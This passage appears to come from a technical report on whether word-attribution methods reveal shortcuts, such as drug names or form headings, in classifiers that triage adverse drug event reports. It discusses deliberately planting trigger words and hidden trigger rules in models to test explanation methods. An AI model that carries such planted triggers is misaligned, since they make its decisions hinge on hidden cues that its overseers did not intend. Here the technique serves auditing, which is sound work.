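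| Classifiers compared | Integrated gradients, all words | Integrated gradients, listed words | Expected gradients, all words | Expected gradients, listed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0.22 to 0.34 | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.22 |
| Ten copies of KB-BERT (average) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Under integrated gradients, the copies agree with one another much more than the different models do. The choice of starting model therefore affects which words matter, and a shortcut in one classifier may be weaker or absent in another trained on the same reports. As with repeated runs of SHAP, the many words with scores near zero lower the agreement measured across all words. The figures for the listed words also warrant some caution, because only 220 words in the reports matched the list, and on these even an untrained model's scores had a τ of 0.18 with those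 of its trained version.

Expected gradients gave a different ranking almost every time the researchers retrained the same model. Some of this variation may come from the method's random sampling of reference reports. Whatever the cause, its global scores are weak evidence about any single word in this study.

Groups of words gave more consistent results. In all four classifiers and with both methods, the listed words scored on average at least six times as high as the others. In untrained models, both averages were close to zero. The classifiers had therefore learned to respond to many of the same signs as the assessors.

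Dürlich and colleagues looked for groups without a prepared list. They took the 8,000 words that pushed each classifier most strongly towards "serious" and used software to cluster them by meaning, then one person labelled the clusters. Integrated gradients produced 164 clusters and expected gradients 193, with 134 labels in common. The researchers did not correlate the two methods' scores directly, so this overlap is the main evidence that the methods agree. Clusters about suicide, ambulances and hallucinations ranked highly under both.

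They ranked the groups with a formula that favours consistent scores:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score of the words in the group and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Three words that each score 0.4 have an importance of 0.4. If the scores are 1.0, 0.2 and 0, the average is still 0.4 but the importance falls to 0.26. The 1 in the denominator keeps the penalty for variation light when all the scores are small.

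The researchers also sorted words by the regulatory criteria for a serious reaction. All five groups had positive importance in every classifier, although nobody had given the models the criteria. Words about death ranked first under expected gradients and first or second under integrated gradients. Birth defects ranked last, but that group contained only four words. The hospitalisation group had 179 words, and averaging over so many may have diluted the effect of its strongest ones. These results are reassuring, but they do not rule out shortcuts, because a model can respond to both "died" and a drug name in the same report.

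### When the label is wrong

When Dürlich and colleagues first examined the misclassified reports, they found very few words with unusual scores. They suspected the labels were at fault and asked one of the agency's assessors to relabel the 345 reports that both GPT-SW3 and SweDeClin-BERT had misclassified. The assessor saw only the text the classifiers used.

| Error shared by both classifiers | Reports | Assessor chose "serious" | Assessor chose "non-serious" |
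|---|---|---|---|
| Missed serious report | 277 | 33% | 65% |
| False alarm | 68 | 44% | 53% |

The assessor found the remaining 7 reports unclear. About 210 of the 345 labels (61%) changed. (According to the study's text, more than half changed in both groups, but its breakdown gives 44% for the false alarms.) So for most of the apparent errors, an expert reading the same text would have made the same prediction.

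Much of the mislabelling comes from a European Medicines Agency guideline, which says that assessors should not downgrade a report the sender marked as serious, even if nothing in it meets the criteria. Assessors do upgrade a report marked non-serious if they find that it meets a criterion. According to Bergman and colleagues, the agency's system did not record when an assessor disagreed with a sender's "serious" label, so developers could not remove these reports from the training data.

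The rule is cautious, which suits drug safety, but it makes the label depend partly on how the sender filled in the form. If one group of senders ticks the "serious" box more readily, a classifier can improve its score by recognising how that group writes. Wrong labels can also make a classifier rely more on shortcuts, as happened in the experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues.

Some of the original labels may still have been right, because a form can contain evidence outside the description, such as in an attachment, that the assessor did not see. This could explain many of the false alarms that stayed "non-serious" in the official data, or the missed reports whose seriousness was not apparent from the text. A single assessor also made all the new judgements, and experts often disagree on this task.

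The new labels also do not give the classifiers' true recall. The assessor reread only reports that both classifiers had got wrong, so every changed label turned an error into a correct prediction, and the scores could only rise. Rereading a sample of the reports the classifiers had got right would probably have uncovered wrong labels there too. An expert who wants to explain errors should still check the labels first, because otherwise more than half the work may go into explaining reasonable predictions.

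### Phrases that mark a consumer's report

With the corrected labels, Dürlich and colleagues looked for words whose scores differed most between correct and wrong predictions. Few of the words had an obvious systematic effect. "Cough" and "product exchange" (a pharmacy's substitution of an equivalent product) scored higher in missed reports than in caught ones for SweDeClin-BERT but lower for GPT-SW3. The list still helped the team choose which explanations to read, about 130 for each classifier.

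In those reports, the researchers noticed headings and standard phrases that the agency's software had added when it combined the reporting form's free-text fields into one description. The table lists five of the six phrases they examined, with their frequency in the training data and their typical scores under integrated gradients.

| Phrase added by the form | Occurrences | Share from consumers | Typical score |
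|---|---|---|---|
| "first reaction after medication:" | 5,173 | 99.7% | negative |
| "reaction not treated" | 3,853 | 99.8% | negative |
| "other causes of adverse reaction:" | 3,433 | 99.7% | near zero |
| "additional information" | 2,123 | 99.1% | near zero |
| "other information:" | 1,903 | 0.1% | near zero |

The negative score for "reaction not treated" may be justified, since a reaction that needed no treatment is less likely to be serious. "First reaction after medication:" is more suspicious. It is only a heading, yet it pushes the prediction towards "non-serious", and it appears in roughly nine out of ten consumer reports and almost no others. The near-zero scores of the other consumer headings are not evidence against a shortcut, because once one heading has identified the sender as a consumer, the others add no information.

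Both classifiers also tended to treat "after", "day", "minute" and "sometimes" as signs of a non-serious report. Dürlich and colleagues connect such words with consumers, who describe the course of a reaction in more detail, while health workers write briefly and use medical terms. The evidence for this link is weaker. Consumers sent 47% of the training reports but wrote about 59% of the text, because their reports averaged 614 characters against 379 for health workers. A word that both groups used at the same rate would have about 59% of its occurrences in consumer reports. "Sometimes" is clearly a consumer word, with 89% of its occurrences in consumer reports, but "after" and "day" are barely above 59%, at 63% and 64%.

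The direction of the scores does not consistently match the sender either. "Minute" pushes towards "non-serious", although only 47% of its occurrences are in consumer reports. "Year" and "suddenly" push towards "serious", although about 70% of their occurrences are in consumer reports. Some time words may instead carry medical information, such as how quickly a reaction began or passed.

Because of these patterns, the researchers compared performance by sender. In all four classifiers, recall was more than 20% lower for consumers than for health workers, and precision was 10% to 20% lower. Correcting the labels raised the scores for both groups, but the gap remained. A patient's report of a serious reaction is therefore more likely to be delayed than a doctor's.

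The form headings probably do not explain the whole gap. If they merely lowered the scores of consumer reports, the classifiers would flag fewer of them, and those they did flag would usually have stronger evidence. Recall would fall, but precision should tend to rise. Precision was lower, which suggests that something else is involved. Consumers may describe reactions in ways that are harder to classify, send a smaller share of serious reports, or tick the "serious" box in more cases that do not meet the criteria. The partial relabelling could not have removed all the errors of this last kind. Dürlich and colleagues did not measure how much recall would change without the headings, so we can identify a likely shortcut from the scores but not the size of its effect.

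### Drug names in the Swedish reports

Drug names also stood out in some of the explanations the researchers read. They did not pursue these because the names varied too much to list completely, and the form phrases were easier to study. The study therefore does not show whether the Swedish classifiers had a shortcut like the one in the over-the-counter case. The agency does not give its classifiers the product name field, but senders can still mention a drug in the description.

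The clusters would probably not have revealed such a shortcut. They contained only the words that pushed most strongly towards "serious", but a false rule about over-the-counter drugs would give the drugs' names negative scores. The clustering software also left about 90% of the selected words outside any cluster. A few clusters consisted of drugs, such as antibiotics, contraceptives and antihistamines, but rare brand names could easily have been among the words left out.

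The search for differences between correct and wrong predictions had a similar gap. A word qualified only if it occurred at least twice in each set of reports. In the invented example with ten over-the-counter drugs and two serious reports on each, a drug name mentioned once per report would occur only twice in total, so it could not occur twice in both the missed and the caught reports.

A dictionary of products would avoid these problems. The expert could use it to link brand names, substances and common misspellings before adding up their scores, and to mark which drugs are sold over the counter. An analyst can also calculate recall for each drug without word scores, by sorting the reports by the product field, which is unavailable to the classifier. This would show whether the missed reports concentrate on certain drugs.

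### Highlighted text for reviewers at the FDA

Explanations can also appear on a reviewer's screen during routine work. The FDA designed InfoViP, its highlighting platform, to help reviewers with the more than 2 million reports the agency receives each year. *Official* (Eglovitch, 2024), a news report on a talk by the FDA's Robert Ball, describes the platform's three main functions: drawing a timeline of events from the text, finding duplicate reports, and sorting reports by whether they contain enough information to assess. Ball and Dal Pan report an F-measure above 0.80 for the best models on the sorting task. InfoViP does not decide whether a reaction was serious, so it is only an indirect guide to how highlighting would work in a triage system.

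Published accounts differ on how far the FDA has put InfoViP into use. The FDA developed a prototype with its safety evaluators in 2018 and 2019, and describes their comments as positive. Eglovitch reports that the agency launched the platform in 2022. In May 2022, Ball and Dal Pan wrote that the FDA was already routinely extracting details such as age from report texts, but was still integrating more complex tools such as duplicate detection. HHS's *Information Visualization Platform (InfoViP) to Support Analysis of adverse event reports*, an undated entry in the US health department's inventory of AI systems, lists it as in development, with no implementation date.

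*Trust but Verify* (Ball, 2024) reports that FDA reviewers accepted an algorithm that found duplicate reports and displayed the clinical details they had in common. One reviewer said it found cases that people would have missed, though someone still had to check each match. Reviewers were much more sceptical of an algorithm that estimated whether a drug had caused a reaction. They said that its estimates were not explained well enough and that they could not take into account what they knew from outside the report. The task is also hard for people. When three experts judged whether the drug was at least a possible cause in each report, all three agreed on only 61% of the reports.

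This difference matters for triage because a reviewer can verify a duplicate by reading two reports side by side, but has no correct answer to compare a highlighted word with. *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance* suggests that users who see explanations might notice a spurious correlation and tell the developers, but it gives no example from InfoViP.

How a tool displays its explanations could make such a discovery unlikely. A screenshot of InfoViP in the same report focuses on features that contributed positively to a classification. If a triage tool did the same, it would highlight "jaundice" and "hospital" but leave "paracetamol" unmarked, because the name pushes the prediction away from "serious". Reviewers would also spend most of their time on flagged reports, while the errors caused by the shortcut would be among the unflagged ones. To find those errors, reviewers would need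 to regularly read a sample of unflagged reports with negative scores visible.

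## Tests with shortcuts whose presence is known in advance

The Swedish researchers found a form heading with suspicious scores, but they could not check whether the scores were right because they did not know what their classifiers had learned. Most users of word scores have the same problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they judge faithfulness through indirect measures, whose conclusions vary between tasks and models. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. They train a model on data in which, for example, an invented word reveals the label, confirm that the model uses the word, and then check whether an explanation ranks it first.

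### Making sure the model uses the shortcut

A model may ignore a planted word if it can predict the labels without it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) therefore separates the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. A faithful explanation should show the features that influence the prediction, even if the model is wrong to use them.

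*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier test that used photographs of dogs and birds whose backgrounds always matched the animal. The test counted an explanation as correct only if it highlighted the background. But a model trained on those photographs could also recognise the animals with the background removed, so an explanation that highlighted the animal might also have been correct.

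Their own design makes the original evidence unreliable. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant a feature that depends on the new label. In a task with two labels, a classifier that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

At $r = 0.5$, the original text contains no information about the label, so a classifier that reaches 97% accuracy on a large test set must be using the planted feature. At $r = 0.8$, a classifier could reach 80% accuracy without that feature.

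A triage classifier learns real evidence and shortcuts together, which tests with random labels don't reproduce. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* used training data that contained both. The researchers took two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, and enlarged each by 20% with copies of texts. They inserted invented symbols into the copies, and these symbols determined the label. Models trained on the enlarged collections correctly labelled nearly 100% of new texts with the symbols, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing.

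Two newer tests control the model more directly. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by hand, so they know exactly how each one calculates its output. In one network, a feature can cancel another, as when a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. The collection also includes a test for language models with a planted trigger word. For *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) wrote hidden trigger rules into the instructions for models that return probabilities in a single step. This needs no training, but a model may process a rule in its instructions differently from an association it learned from thousands of reports.

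### Single words, combinations and word order

Eshuijs and colleagues ran the recent test closest to a drug-name shortcut, planting actors' names in film reviews. They made two versions of 1,000 positive reviews, one with a name the model had learned to treat as negative and one with a neutral name. A method that can detect the shortcut should give the learned name the larger score. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients did, whether the shortcut was rare or common in the training data.

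Eshuijs and colleagues designed a method that did as well as LIME and left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which would make it easier to set a threshold. The method takes the scores from the attention heads that push the output towards a label, and needs one pass through the model instead of LIME's 3,000. They tested it only on GPT-2 and only on names, and they warn that it could highlight a full stop if the model has collected information from the sentence there. They also compared the scores without their signs, which an expert reviewing missed reports would need.

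*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* used three kinds of planted shortcut. In the simplest, one symbol indicated the label. In the second, a symbol indicated the label only if another symbol was also in the text. In the third, only the order of two symbols indicated the label. The table shows precision, the share of top-ranked words that were planted symbols, averaged over the three datasets. It counts the top word for the single-symbol shortcut and the top two words for the others. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word.

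| Model and method | One symbol | Symbol in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LSTM, length of the gradient | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

LIME found single symbols almost every time in both models, but missed about a quarter of the symbols that worked in pairs. A precision of 0.5 on a pair usually means that the method found one symbol and missed the other. The missed symbol can be ranked far down the list of words. With one way of condensing BERT's gradients into word scores, a reader of the Wikipedia comments would have had to go about 70 words down the list to find both symbols.

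The success of the plain gradient in BERT is surprising, because gradients shrink when a probability is close to 0 or 1. In a word-count classifier, however, every word's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The length of a gradient is always positive, so it can show that "paracetamol" matters to BERT, but finding the direction of its effect requires another method.

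Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. The figures for integrated gradients in BERT come from the best configuration, which explains the log-odds and uses the mask token as the baseline. Explaining the probability instead lowered precision on single symbols from 0.80 to 0.52. With the padding token as the baseline, precision on ordered pairs was only 0.20. The Swedish researchers relied partly on integrated gradients, so a heading with near-zero scores in their study could still have influenced the classifiers. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not be repeatable.

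Shortcuts that either of two words can trigger, such as "paracetamol" or "Doliprane" in an earlier example, cause a different problem. Delaunay tested such rules on five models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. SHAP recovered the interaction between the two words in 89% to 100% of cases when it explained the log-odds, compared with 57% to 82% when it explained the probability. Delaunay attributes the difference to probabilities flattening near 0 and 1. For rules that required both words, SHAP did about equally well on both scales. Switching to log-odds needs no extra queries, so a developer whose classifier returns very confident predictions could easily compare explanations on both scales.

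Zhou and colleagues tested whether attention weights would reveal a shortcut that should have been easy to find. They assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention (10.3% on average over 11 training runs).

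In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label, and those in the first half were irrelevant. The two groups received almost the same share of attention, about 12% each, so an expert looking at these weights would have had no reason to suspect one group more than the other.

### Length, style and missing words

Word scores are poorly suited to finding a shortcut that is spread over the whole text, because each score covers only one word. Suppose a classifier has learned that consumers write long reports and lowers the log-odds of "serious" by 0.01 for every word. The total reduction for a 300-word report is 3, as much as "paracetamol" caused in the first word-count example. But each word scores only −0.01, so none would appear among the top ten. An expert could add up all the scores and compare long reports with short ones, but only after thinking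 of length as a possible cause.

Style has a similar effect, since a formal tone depends on many small word choices. Most tests that plant shortcuts in text avoid this kind. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* used only shortcuts made of words, partly because a reader would struggle to recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words.

Experiments with images give some idea of what to expect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Gradient methods highlighted the tag and the stripes when the networks used them, but all the methods tested did poorly with the blur. Zhou and colleagues altered photographs of birds in five ways, including changes to brightness and colour. The altered area covered 40%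 of the image on average and was the only useful evidence, but SHAP, the best of five methods, gave it only 69% of the total score.

They also found that explanations often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. If only positive images have a watermark, a model can also use a missing watermark as a sign that an image is negative. The same could happen in triage with a heading such as "Reason for seriousness", which new reports lack. The classifier may treat the missing heading as evidence that a report is non-serious, and LIME cannot show this because it scores only words in the text.

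### When two methods disagree

Without a planted shortcut, comparing two explanation methods may not show whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, because the methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* gives the scores that four methods assigned to the name "eastwood" in one film review. One method gave it the highest score in the text, one gave it a middling score, and two gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could have found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

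Researchers measure such disagreement in several ways. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a study of six methods on four benchmarks found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. *PLEX* (2025), which proposes a faster alternative to LIME, compared the two on emotion detection. They chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but their top two words overlapped by only 55% and their top three by about 50%. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) uses the Jaccard index, the number of words that two lists share divided by the number of different words in both:

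$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two lists of 20 words with 10 in common contain 30 different words, so their index is 0.33. The index ignores the order within each list, so "paracetamol" counts as a full match even if it is first in one list and twentieth in the other.

Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless because the methods measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and remove features in the same way. Agreement is also weak evidence, because LIME and SHAP both remove words and can fail in the same way if the classifier behaves oddly on text with missing words.

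### Searching with and without a suspect

In the tests so far, researchers check whether a method highlights a feature they already have in mind. This resembles the over-the-counter case after someone noticed the drug names, which is when explanations are most useful. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports that word scores were effective at identifying biased predictions in hate speech detection, and better at it than a language model acting as a judge, but were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. By analogy, a company could use word scores to find reports in which a drug name influenced the prediction, but should not choose between two triage classifiers by comparing their scores for drug names.

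Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case, in which nobody suspects a particular feature. A developer with no reason to suspect the hospital tag may look only at images without it. For such images, the researchers compared explanations from a network that relied on the tag with those from a clean network. Similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the four gradient methods, on a scale where 1 means identical. The researchers concluded that a developer would not notice the fault from the explanations.

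A similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 is only weak to moderate, so the explanations did differ, and the result does not strongly support that conclusion. However, a developer normally has no clean network for comparison, and two clean networks might also differ, just as copies of the same Swedish classifier ranked words differently after retraining. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts, but it also compares models with and without the shortcut. A measurable difference between their explanations does not show that a person would notice something is wrong.

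Another approach is to look for predictions with unusual explanations. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) does this for classifiers that combine an image with a text. It calculates how much of a prediction comes from the image, the text and their interaction, then compares this profile with those of reference examples. In one test, a planted line naming a site raised the text's share from 41% to 73%. The method flagged all the planted image shortcuts it was tested on and 74% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms.

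A triage team could try the same idea with groups of words, such as drug names, symptoms and form headings. But a common shortcut would not look unusual. In the Swedish data, the suspicious heading "first reaction after medication:" appeared in about four in ten training reports, so it would also appear often in a typical reference set.

*UNMASK* starts from the data instead of the explanations. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns as short rules that a program can check, such as "the text has more than 100 words". The system keeps the rules that correlate with the same label in two separate parts of the data. This finds patterns that single-word statistics miss. In a collection of online comments, the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults, while UNMASK also found patterns that mentioned six of eight demographic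 groups. In one set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, nine of its ten strongest patterns concerned length, formatting or other non-word features.

These patterns are only associated with the label, so UNMASK then edits them out of sample texts and checks whether the classifier's predictions change. It cannot find shortcuts that no simple rule can express, including most differences of topic and style. For triage, it would be a useful complement to word scores because it could identify report length as a possible shortcut, which an expert reading highlighted words would probably never suspect.

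### False alarms

An explanation can also make a clean model look faulty. Adebayo and colleagues added the hospital tag to images and explained them with two networks, one that relied on the tag and one that ignored it. They then measured how closely each explanation resembled one that highlights only the tag. With integrated gradients, the results were:

| Images | Network relied on the tag | Network ignored the tag |
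|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For the dogs, the explanations pointed to the shortcut almost as strongly in the clean network as in the faulty one. With plain gradients, the clean network looked slightly worse (0.76 versus 0.71). Integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a bright tag on a dark background may get a high score partly because it is bright.

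In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to recognise sentences containing "apple" or "banana". They then inserted "peach" into 95% of the sentences with one of those words, but only in the test data, so the model could not have learned to rely on it. Their unfaithfulness score, which runs from 0 to 100, rose from 60.9 to 70.8 for SHAP and from 62.3 to 68.0 for integrated gradients, but only from 58.0 to 58.5 for LIME.

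This result is weaker than it looks. The measure was already close to 60 before "peach" appeared, and part of it penalises scores for changing with the model's output, even though good scores should do so. A transformer may also treat "peach" somewhat like "apple" because the words have similar meanings, in which case a score for "peach" would be correct. The ranking of the methods still agrees with the other tests on text, where LIME was usually dependable for single words.

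False alarms matter most when no particular shortcut is suspected beforehand. Suppose a method highlights 90% of the drug names that a classifier uses as shortcuts and 30% of the harmless ones. If an expert checks 100 names, 10 of which are shortcuts, the method highlights 9 shortcuts and 27 harmless names, so only a quarter of the highlighted names are shortcuts. If the expert instead checks names that already looked suspicious, and half of them are shortcuts, the share rises to three quarters. A highlighted name is therefore much stronger evidence of a shortcut when there is already a reason to suspect it, such as low recall for that drug.

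### Whether people find the fault

Even a correct explanation helps only if someone understands it. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course ten of its predictions, including one wolf labeled as a husky and one husky labeled as a wolf. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cause. After LIME highlighted the snow, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

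"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, reports a study of two classifiers that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One relied on words such as those in message headers, and the other was trained on cleaned data. The second did worse on the original test set but better on new websites, with 69% accuracy against 57%. Online workers who were not experts in machine learning compared the two using LIME's word scores for a few well-chosen posts, and 89% of them picked the better classifier.

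Both results are encouraging, but the faults were easy to recognise. Snow is obviously not part of a wolf, and nearly half the students had thought of snow without help. The wolf study also had no clean classifier for comparison, so we can't tell how many students would have judged a sound one faulty.

Adebayo and colleagues included that comparison. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants had been told about possible shortcuts. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, TCAV measures how strongly predictions depend on a concept the user chooses, and influence functions show the training examples that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

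| Explanation | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the three explanation methods led the typical participant to reject the faulty model, although they did make people less confident in it. With a warning, only TCAV led the typical participant to reject it. Warned participants who used SmoothGrad, the method closest to word scores, gave the faulty model a median rating of 3. This was one point below the clean model but in the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not reject it. These figures may be too pessimistic for triage, because a drug safety expert would know the subject much better than these participants knew image classifiers, and a drug name is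 easier to read than a heat map. They still suggest that a general request to "look at the explanations" is a poor safeguard.

Explanations can also make people accept wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were, on tasks that included judging whether reviews were positive. Explanations, including highlighted words, made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct. Their final answers were no more accurate than when they saw the advice without explanations.

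*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed data on judging reviews and found that most types of explanation added almost nothing to what people could already work out for themselves. Highlighted words had moderate value for detecting deceptive texts, where people are less sure of themselves. Deciding whether a patient was hospitalized is more like judging a review than detecting deception. If a triage tool wrongly labels a report non-serious because of a drug name, it could leave that name unmarked and highlight "recovered at home" instead. The assessor would learn nothing new from the highlight but might feel more confident in the label.

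### Testing the explanation method before relying on it

Official guidance has begun to ask for explanations and, in some cases, for evidence that they work. The CIOMS report, *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance*, asks organisations to verify that the explanation method is fit for purpose. The European Commission's draft Annex 22 to the rules on good manufacturing practice, released for consultation in July 2025, asks manufacturers to record which features contributed to a model's decisions during testing. It names SHAP and LIME as suitable techniques where they apply, and asks for a review of whether the features are appropriate. The draft covers AI in the manufacture of medicines, not the triage of adverse event reports.

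A review of features is only as good as the method that produces the scores. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a dry run, in which developers first train a model that is certain to use a known feature and check that the planned method highlights it. For a triage classifier, this could work as follows:

1. Invent a drug name and add it to some non-serious training reports, about as often as a real over-the-counter name occurs.
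2. Train one copy of the classifier on these reports, and another on data in which the name occurs equally often with both labels.
3. Insert the name into serious reports that neither copy has seen, and confirm that it makes the first copy miss more of them but has little effect on the second.
4. Explain the predictions of both copies with the method, baseline and number of variants planned for the real classifier.
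5. Count how often the name appears among the words that an expert would see.

If the name is in the top ten words for 90% of the reports that the first copy missed, but for only 5% of the same reports in the second copy, the method is good enough for this kind of shortcut. If it appears about equally often in both, the scores are little help in telling whether the classifier uses the name. If the first copy doesn't miss more reports than the second, it hasn't learned the shortcut, and the developers need to plant the name more often before they can judge the method.

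The developers should repeat the test with other shortcuts they consider plausible, such as a form heading or a pair of brand names, because success with single words did not carry over to pairs in the planted tests. They should also use the same software as in production. Lee and colleagues found a discrepancy in a popular library's implementation of an attribution method only because they knew what the scores should have been.

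A dry run with an invented name is probably too easy in one respect. The transformer has no associations with that name from its earlier training on general text, so all the name's influence comes from the planted reports and is concentrated in one word. A transformer may already associate a real name such as "paracetamol" with mild complaints, and that association may be spread over "headache", "tablet" and "pharmacy" as well. Planting a real but rarely reported drug name would be a harder test.

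## Checking that changing the word changes the decision

A dry run shows whether an explanation method can find a certain kind of shortcut, but not whether the real classifier uses the suspected word. An expert can check this by changing only that word in a report and running the classifier again. Such a change is a counterfactual edit if the correct label stays the same. A swap tests one suspected word in a report that someone could have sent, unlike the random deletions of LIME and SHAP.

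### The drug-name test

In the over-the-counter case, developers could test the drug name as follows:

1. Collect serious reports that name an over-the-counter drug. Keep those that describe a regulatory criterion, such as a hospital stay, so that the correct label does not depend on the drug.
2. Copy each report and replace the drug's name with a prescription drug or a neutral placeholder, such as "the medicine". Replace every mention, including brand names and misspellings.
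3. Run the classifier on both versions.
4. Calculate the average change in probability, and count how many decisions flip in each direction.

For $n$ reports, the average paired change is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[p(\text{serious} \mid x_i') - p(\text{serious} \mid x_i)\bigr]$$

where $x_i$ is the original report and $x_i'$ is the edited copy. In the naive Bayes example, the report that mentioned drug A and a hospital scored 0.33. A placeholder that never occurred in the training data has no effect on the odds, so replacing the name raises the score to 0.89. The change is 0.56, and the decision flips if the cut-off is 0.5.

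Counting only flips can miss a strong effect. If a swap raises another report's score from 0.03 to 0.30, the report stays below the cut-off, but its log-odds rise by 2.6, almost as much as in the first case (2.8). Developers should therefore also record the change in log-odds.

The test can also show how much of a recall gap the name causes. In an earlier invented example, a classifier caught 2 of 20 serious reports on over-the-counter drugs but 93% of those on prescription drugs. If it catches 14 of the 20 after the swap, recall rises from 10% to 70%, so the name accounts for most of the gap. Other clues, such as "bought at the supermarket", may account for the rest. Deleting the suspicious heading from the Swedish consumer reports would give a similar estimate for that heading.

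Developers should test the reports the classifier caught as well as those it missed. If they tested only the misses, even a meaningless edit would seem to help, because a missed report can only flip to "serious".

### Comparing the swap with harmless edits

Some classifiers can change their answers after almost any kind of edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The 14.9% alone would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

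They then re-examined a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style in medical triage. They gave two Llama models 100 patient descriptions and compared each edit to gender or style with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect from the edit than from the paraphrase, all for colourful language in the smaller model and none for gender.

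A control paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit being tested, because larger paraphrases can flip more decisions. As paraphrases went from changing 5% of the text to changing 60%, the smaller model's flip rate rose from 6% to 14% on the question of whether patients could look after themselves at home. Running the unchanged text several times is not a sufficient control, because it measures only random variation. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the effect exceeded the models' random variation, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

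These results do not show that the models ignore gender. The sample was small, and Yang and colleagues point out that a paraphrase can alter the clinical meaning, which makes the comparison too strict. Two edits with the same flip rate can also have different effects. Suppose a drug-name swap flips 20 of 200 reports, all towards "serious", while a paraphrase flips 10 in each direction. Both have a flip rate of 10%, but only the swap changes recall.

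A shortcut should push predictions in a consistent direction, so the signed change is more informative. Yang and colleagues found such a push when they asked a model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. However, it flipped the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the model was usually too confident for a shift of that size to change its answer.

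### Other drugs, the reverse swap and a human check

Replacing one over-the-counter drug with another is a useful control because the edit is the same size as the main swap. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency department triage, uses a similar design. One version of each case changes only the patient's gender, another swaps the first name for another from the same gender and racial group, and a third removes both gender and name.

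For drug names, this control can also help show what the classifier learned, which the over-the-counter case left open. If the classifier learned a false rule about all over-the-counter drugs, swapping one name for another should change the probability little, while swapping in a prescription drug's name should raise it. If it learned to lower the probability for only a few names, swapping in a different over-the-counter name should also raise it.

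Developers should also make the reverse swap, putting over-the-counter names into serious reports on prescription drugs. If the classifier uses the name as suspected, the probability should fall. If it rises after both swaps, the classifier may be reacting to something unnatural in the edited reports.

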